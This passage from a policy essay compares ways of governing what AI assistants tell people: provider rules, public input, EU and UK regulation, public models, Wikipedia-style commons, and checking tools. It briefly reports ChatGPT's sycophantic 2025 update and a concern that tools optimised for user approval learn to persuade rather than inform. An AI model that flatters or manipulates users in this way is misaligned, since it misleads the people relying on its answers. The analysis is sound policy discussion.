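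| Regulation | Officials acting under a law | Complain to the regulator or go to court |
| Competition and interoperability | Each user | Switch |
| Public provision | A public body | Complain, vote or use something else |
| A commons governed by contributors | The people who write it | Edit, argue or start a rival copy |

### Rules that providers write for themselves

The strongest argument for leaving providers in charge is that they know their own systems best and can change them fastest. Some also publish how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Publishing these rules helps users complain. For example, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, so critics could show that the company had broken its own rule.

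But the rule did not prevent the failure, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company that writes the rules also interprets them and can rewrite them. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could see the instructions about "politically incorrect" claims that it added in July 2025, but they had no power to block them. Under this arrangement, an owner who wants slanted answers already has the control he needs to get them.

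*How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection about education. If a teacher misjudges a student's work, the student can ask another teacher or check a textbook, and the teacher is responsible for the mistake. Students now ask AI systems whether they have understood something, but there is no comparable process of appeal. An AI company may consult experts, but its procedures exist to manage products and risks and are poorly suited to deciding what counts as understanding a subject. The paper goes too far when it describes intervention as impossible, because a provider can change a particular answer and students can still check a chatbot's answers against a textbook, although their teachers can't correct the system.

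### Asking the public

A provider can give outsiders some say over its rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI model should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants used an online tool called Polis to propose statements and vote on other people's, casting more than 38,000 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, so the researchers could look for statements with support in every group as well as a majority overall.

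About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set of principles. The two models had similar political leanings and did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test that covers nine social categories, such as age and disability.

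Public input did not make the model noticeably less capable. But Anthropic and its partner chose the country and the method, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights. Anthropic itself wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, with feedback from outside experts. OpenAI also used public input in 2025, when it compared the preferences of more than 1,000 people in different countries with its Model Spec and changed some passages.

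A company can learn from these exercises where its rules would surprise people. They do little to hold the company accountable, because it decides when to ask and what to do with the answers. Looking for agreement also tends to exclude the most disputed questions, where the power to slant answers matters most.

### What European regulators can demand

A regulator can compel a company to act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect a year earlier. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for many open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for "systemic risks", reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the provider to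 change it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Little of this concerns whether everyday answers are right. The code of practice accompanying the Act lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which might cover a provider that deliberately steered voters, but not one whose model gave an out-of-date tax allowance. The summaries of training data must list the most heavily used web domains, but this would give only limited warning of Chinese state media, since most of that text comes from other sites that copied it.

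The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, applies more directly to the problem. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". This category covers search services with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

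From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for elections, public health, media pluralism and several other interests. It must also undergo independent audits and publish an archive of its ads. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Approved researchers will be able to request unpublished data from OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

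It is less clear which of ChatGPT's answers the designation covers, because the assistant often replies without searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves web pages but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider the question open, noting that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two and that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. On Stan's reading, the answer the patient got about ibuprofen would fall under the strictest rules if ChatGPT looked it up but not if the model relied on its training, and she might not notice which had happened.

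Experience with other companies suggests that DSA auditors can be candid without changing much. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. Its auditor rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but only the Commission can make the company act. Scott and Jahangir add that these reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

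The best argument for regulation is that officials can get information that users can't, under laws that elected politicians passed and courts can interpret. The main danger is that a government may use the same powers to protect itself, as the Chinese content rules described earlier allow. European law has better safeguards, since companies can challenge the Commission in court. But the DSA requires companies to reduce harm to "civic discourse", and a future Commission could interpret that phrase to suit itself, which a court might take years to correct.

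### Competition and Google's summaries

Competition lets people leave a bad source without any official having to decide what is true, but only if they have other sources they can realistically use.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, after finding that Google handles more than 90% of UK searches. The status lets the CMA impose tailored rules on Google, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing. News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026) reports that the status covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, though the CMA is keeping that exclusion under review.

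The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers stop it from using their search content to train generative AI models or write AI answers. This also applies to Gemini's use, even though the CMA's designation of Google does not cover Gemini. Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI answers and give readers a clear way to reach them. Since 17 June, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) has also required Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

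Attribution is probably the most useful of these rules for readers. Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that AI summaries do harm when the interface hides the sources, the summary replaces the originals, and the people who wrote them can neither contest how the platform uses their work nor share in the revenue. Companies could avoid this by showing sources by default and offering several side by side. A patient could then see that two medical sites disagree about ibuprofen, which a single confident paragraph would conceal. The benefit is limited, though, if most users never follow the links.

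Publishers have been slow to use their new right to opt out of Google's AI search features. Google opened the opt-out to sites worldwide on 31 August, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data*, and controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027. But a site or page that leaves one of these features has to leave them all. Many publishers were waiting to find out how many readers the features sent them, and the head of one publishing company said "everyone is holding off".

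Google has now released those figures worldwide, ahead of the CMA's deadline of 3 December. It says half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features get a higher click-through rate there than from search overall. International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports an independent check of ten sites, in which the average rate was 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in ordinary web search. Both findings could be true, since rates vary widely with the type of page and ten sites is a tiny sample. Some publishers told Digiday that clicks would not settle the matter, because they also sell brands the prospect of appearing in AI answers. Those sales give publishers a poor incentive to protect the quality of the answers.

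Opting out may also make the summaries worse. If careful publishers leave, Google will rely more on those that stay. A similar shift has happened in English web data, where independent public broadcasters have nearly vanished while government-controlled outlets remain. The CMA expects the opposite because it thinks the rule will give publishers more bargaining power with Google. This would help them fund better work, though that depends on whether Google pays them to stay.

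In September 2026, the CMA also proposed that Android and Chrome users in the UK would pick a search service when they first use the phone or browser and get a prompt to choose again every year. AI assistants could be among the options if they meet criteria that include fair attribution. The CMA expected to decide by the end of 2026.

Screens that ask users to choose a search engine may not change much. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google users actively choose a search engine, and Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points.

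The European Commission has tried to make products that compete with Google's more useful. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give competing assistants access to Android features such as voice activation and the ability to act in other apps, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google must also share anonymized data on searches and clicks with competitors, including AI services that search the web. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions. Sharing the data could help a small competitor improve its answers, but searches reveal a great deal about people, and good anonymization removes some of the detail that makes the data useful.

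Competition among providers leaves ample room for disagreement, and capturing one provider does not give control of the others. Its main weakness is that users can punish only the failures they notice. Rival assistants also share many errors, and the comparison of global and local aggregators suggested that matching sources to topics matters more than the number of companies.

### A public model

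Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) ask in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* whether AI should be free for anyone to use, like a public library. They argue that companies shouldn't be able to reserve the benefits for people who can pay, because the public wrote most of what the models learned from. The AI Act puts duties on providers but gives citizens no right to use an AI service.

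Their forecast that shortages of energy and network capacity will force companies to restrict access is less convincing. It relies on 1.47 billion phone users all reaching a peak of 60 AI requests a second each at the same time. But the moral argument doesn't depend on this forecast, because companies can raise prices or withdraw a free service for other reasons.

Switzerland has built a public model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the training code and the methods for reconstructing the data. They also removed text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling, even where the text dated from before the opt-out. An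 outsider who suspects bias can therefore look for its cause in the data, which is impossible with most commercial models.

Training the larger version took roughly six million hours of graphics processor time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $12 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and running the model for users. Training used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual rule of thumb of six per parameter per token. That is below the threshold of 10²⁵ above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and far fewer than leading companies now use.

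In its developers' tests, Apertus performed about as well as other fully open models of its size. But it was well behind the best commercial models when it was released, and those have improved greatly since. Switzerland's national telecom company, Swisscom, offers it to businesses, and a nonprofit called Public AI provides a free chat service. Its audience is tiny compared with ChatGPT's, so it has little influence over what most people hear from AI. It could still be useful to a hospital that needs a backup it can run itself, or to researchers who need a model they can fully inspect.

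A public provider also depends on whoever funds it. In March 2025 the US government put nearly all the staff of Voice of America, its international broadcaster, on leave. An assistant funded the same way could disappear as quickly, or its managers might steer it away from answers that would annoy ministers. Long-term funding and an independent board make both outcomes harder to bring about, and if the model's weights are open, a university elsewhere could keep running the last version. But legal protections alone are not enough, since Voice of America had a law protecting its editorial independence.

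### Knowledge that its contributors govern

Wikipedia gives much of the power to the people who write and edit it. Almost anyone can edit most of its articles. Claims that someone might challenge need a published, reliable source, and articles should represent the significant views in such sources in proportion to their prominence. Editors argue about the wording on public discussion pages, and each article's history records who changed what. On the English edition, an elected committee handles serious disputes about conduct but generally doesn't rule on what an article should say.

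Editors can also restrain the organization that runs the site. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation planned to test AI-written summaries at the top of some articles, but it paused the test after editors objected strongly. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed its AI-generated text. Contributors who lose an argument with the Foundation can leave and use the text elsewhere, because its license lets anyone copy it. Many Spanish-speaking editors did so in 2002 because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising.

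Wikipedia as a whole is hard to capture because it has so many authors, but a small group can take over a small edition. For about a decade, a group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia blocked opponents and slanted articles toward far-right nationalism, including articles on crimes of the Second World War. Outsiders could document the abuse from the public record, but the record didn't stop the group. The wider Wikimedia community banned one of the group's leaders in 2020. The English edition has far more editors, but they aren't representative, even though anyone can edit. Most are men, and relatively few live in poorer countries.

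AI companies can use the text without accepting any of this governance. An assistant that summarizes a disputed article usually leaves out the argument behind it, and a reader who spots a mistake can't edit the summary. The Foundation sells companies faster and more convenient access through Wikimedia Enterprise. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. The money helps pay for servers, but it doesn't replace the people who might have become volunteers after visiting the site. A few large customers could also gain influence if the Foundation came to need their money.

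Li and colleagues want to govern AI tutors in a similar way. They propose an "open cognitive graph", a public map of what students need to learn. Its links would record which ideas a student needs first and which misunderstandings are common. AI systems could suggest links, but teachers and subject experts would decide which to accept, and every link would show who contributed it, the evidence for it and when someone last checked it. Material that experts agree on would form a "trunk", with "branches" where communities could teach differently.

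Teachers could read and argue about a map like this, which they can't do with a model's parameters. A tutor built on a language model might not follow the map, so somebody would still have to test the tutor. And volunteers are better at maintaining material that changes slowly. They could not have corrected Claude's misdirected requests, for example, because the fault was in Anthropic's servers.

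### Tools that help people check

Better tools for checking claims would help under every arrangement. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, proposes "community notes for everything", which would show helpful context beside potentially misleading content anywhere on the internet. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* adds tests of whether an AI system is biased, flattering or manipulative, and a tool that would show where a claim came from and how robust it is. With that tool, the patient could see at once whether the advice about ibuprofen came from a large trial or a forum post. She might still be unable to judge the trial, but she would have better grounds for deciding whether to defer.

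Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* discusses what will happen once AI systems do much of the work of building these tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build a strong one quickly. The hard parts would be getting people to trust the right tools and making sure the tools lead them to the truth.

Forethought is concerned about what it calls trust lock-in, in which people adopt tools they trust and a widely used tool then gains more trust. Someone with an agenda could build a tool that only seems neutral. More probably, a mediocre tool could arrive early and keep its users after better ones exist, especially if its owner profits when the tool praises itself and criticizes its rivals.

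The argument is theoretical, but search engines offer some evidence for it. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a third of the Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks preferred to keep using Bing. Some people had evidently stayed with Google because they had never properly tried Bing. Most went back to Google, though, which suggests that much of its lead did not come from this kind of lock-in. Users of a fact-checking tool would find it harder to discover that they had chosen badly, since it can take hundreds of scored answers to tell a good tool from a slightly worse one.

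Forethought's other main concern is epistemic misalignment, in which a tool may lead people away from the truth in ways nobody can detect. The risk is smaller in forecasting, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. It is greatest in areas such as philosophy, where people struggle to tell a clarifying idea from a merely satisfying one. A tool trained on what its users find helpful might learn to persuade them rather than help them. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a self-described work of speculative fiction, depicts AI systems that help people preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

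Forethought recommends releasing useful tools early and letting people inspect them, so that they can settle disputes about which to trust. Ideally, well-funded organizations that serve the public would build these tools. Few organizations fit that description, so Forethought suggests that smaller ones with better incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools. Full Fact's planned benchmark would be an example.

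### The case for waiting

Acting early also carries risks, because the people who design a tool or a rule may be wrong about the facts. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A fact-checking tool that treated the WHO as the final authority would have labeled correct claims false when they were most useful. If every AI assistant had used that tool, researchers who disagreed would have found it harder to be heard. Relying on the WHO was reasonable at the time, and most people would have done worse by trusting their own judgment, but it would have been a mistake to build a system in which nobody could easily challenge its claims.

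Early rules can also fit later technology badly. European officials have had to treat ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA's categories predate it. The CMA revised its proposals on choice screens within eight months, partly because many people had begun to search with AI assistants. Complicated rules may also protect the leading companies, which can afford more lawyers than their competitors.

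Forethought replies that waiting doesn't prevent lock-in, since some tool will be first anyway. If the people who worry most about misplaced trust hold back, less careful developers will get the advantage. This is a good reason for several organizations to start building tools now, but a weaker reason for a government to endorse one, because official approval would give that tool more trust than it had earned from its users.

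Among early measures, the objections apply much more strongly to an official fact-checker than to transparency rules. A law that requires companies to show their sources, keep a record of changes and let researchers test their systems doesn't commit anyone to a view about viruses, and people can repeal it if it turns out to be a mistake. The effects of an official fact-checker would be much harder to undo after everyone had spent a decade learning to trust it.

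### Dividing the power to correct

Dividing the power between two bodies makes it harder to abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each body has a 10% chance of approving a self-serving change and a 90% chance of approving a needed correction, and that they decide independently.

| Who must approve a change | Self-serving change passes | Needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 90% |
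| Both of two bodies | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two bodies | 19% | 99% |

Requiring both bodies to agree blocks nearly all the abuse, but almost twice as many needed corrections fail. The bodies must also be independent. If there is a 5% chance that one government or company controls both, the chance of a self-serving change rises from 1% to about 6%.

For urgent errors, it would be better to let the provider act at once and have an independent body review the change afterward. This would combine the provider's competence with some accountability. The patient would get the corrected advice about ibuprofen the same day. A self-serving change would also take effect, but only until the review, unless the reviewers had been captured too. The DSA's audits and data access could supply part of the review, but the reviewers would also need the power to order a reversal, which auditors lack, as the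 Pornhub case illustrates.

Competition and a commons can protect people when both the provider and the reviewers fail. Users need to be able to take their records to another assistant, and assistants need to credit the public sources they use so that readers can check those sources and contribute to them. A public model can serve as a backup, and researchers can examine how it works. It does not have to match the best commercial models for either purpose, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

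The review would be expensive for a charity, though not for a large AI company. Checking for the two-point fall in accuracy discussed earlier in each of 14 languages takes about 62,000 scored answers. At ten minutes each, that is around 10,000 hours, or six years of one person's work, for one update and one set of topics. Comparing the old and new versions on the same questions would reduce the work considerably. If providers pay for the review, the money should go through a fund they don't control, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

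Other drawbacks are harder to express in money. Researchers who study real conversations may see private medical questions, so the law has to limit what data they can take away. Publishers who use their right to leave may take good information with them. Companies will contest the rules in court, as Google is doing, and people will keep using the systems as they are in the meantime. Providers could start publishing a dated record of every change to their rules and system prompts now. This would cost very little, and reviewers need to know about a change before they can reverse it.
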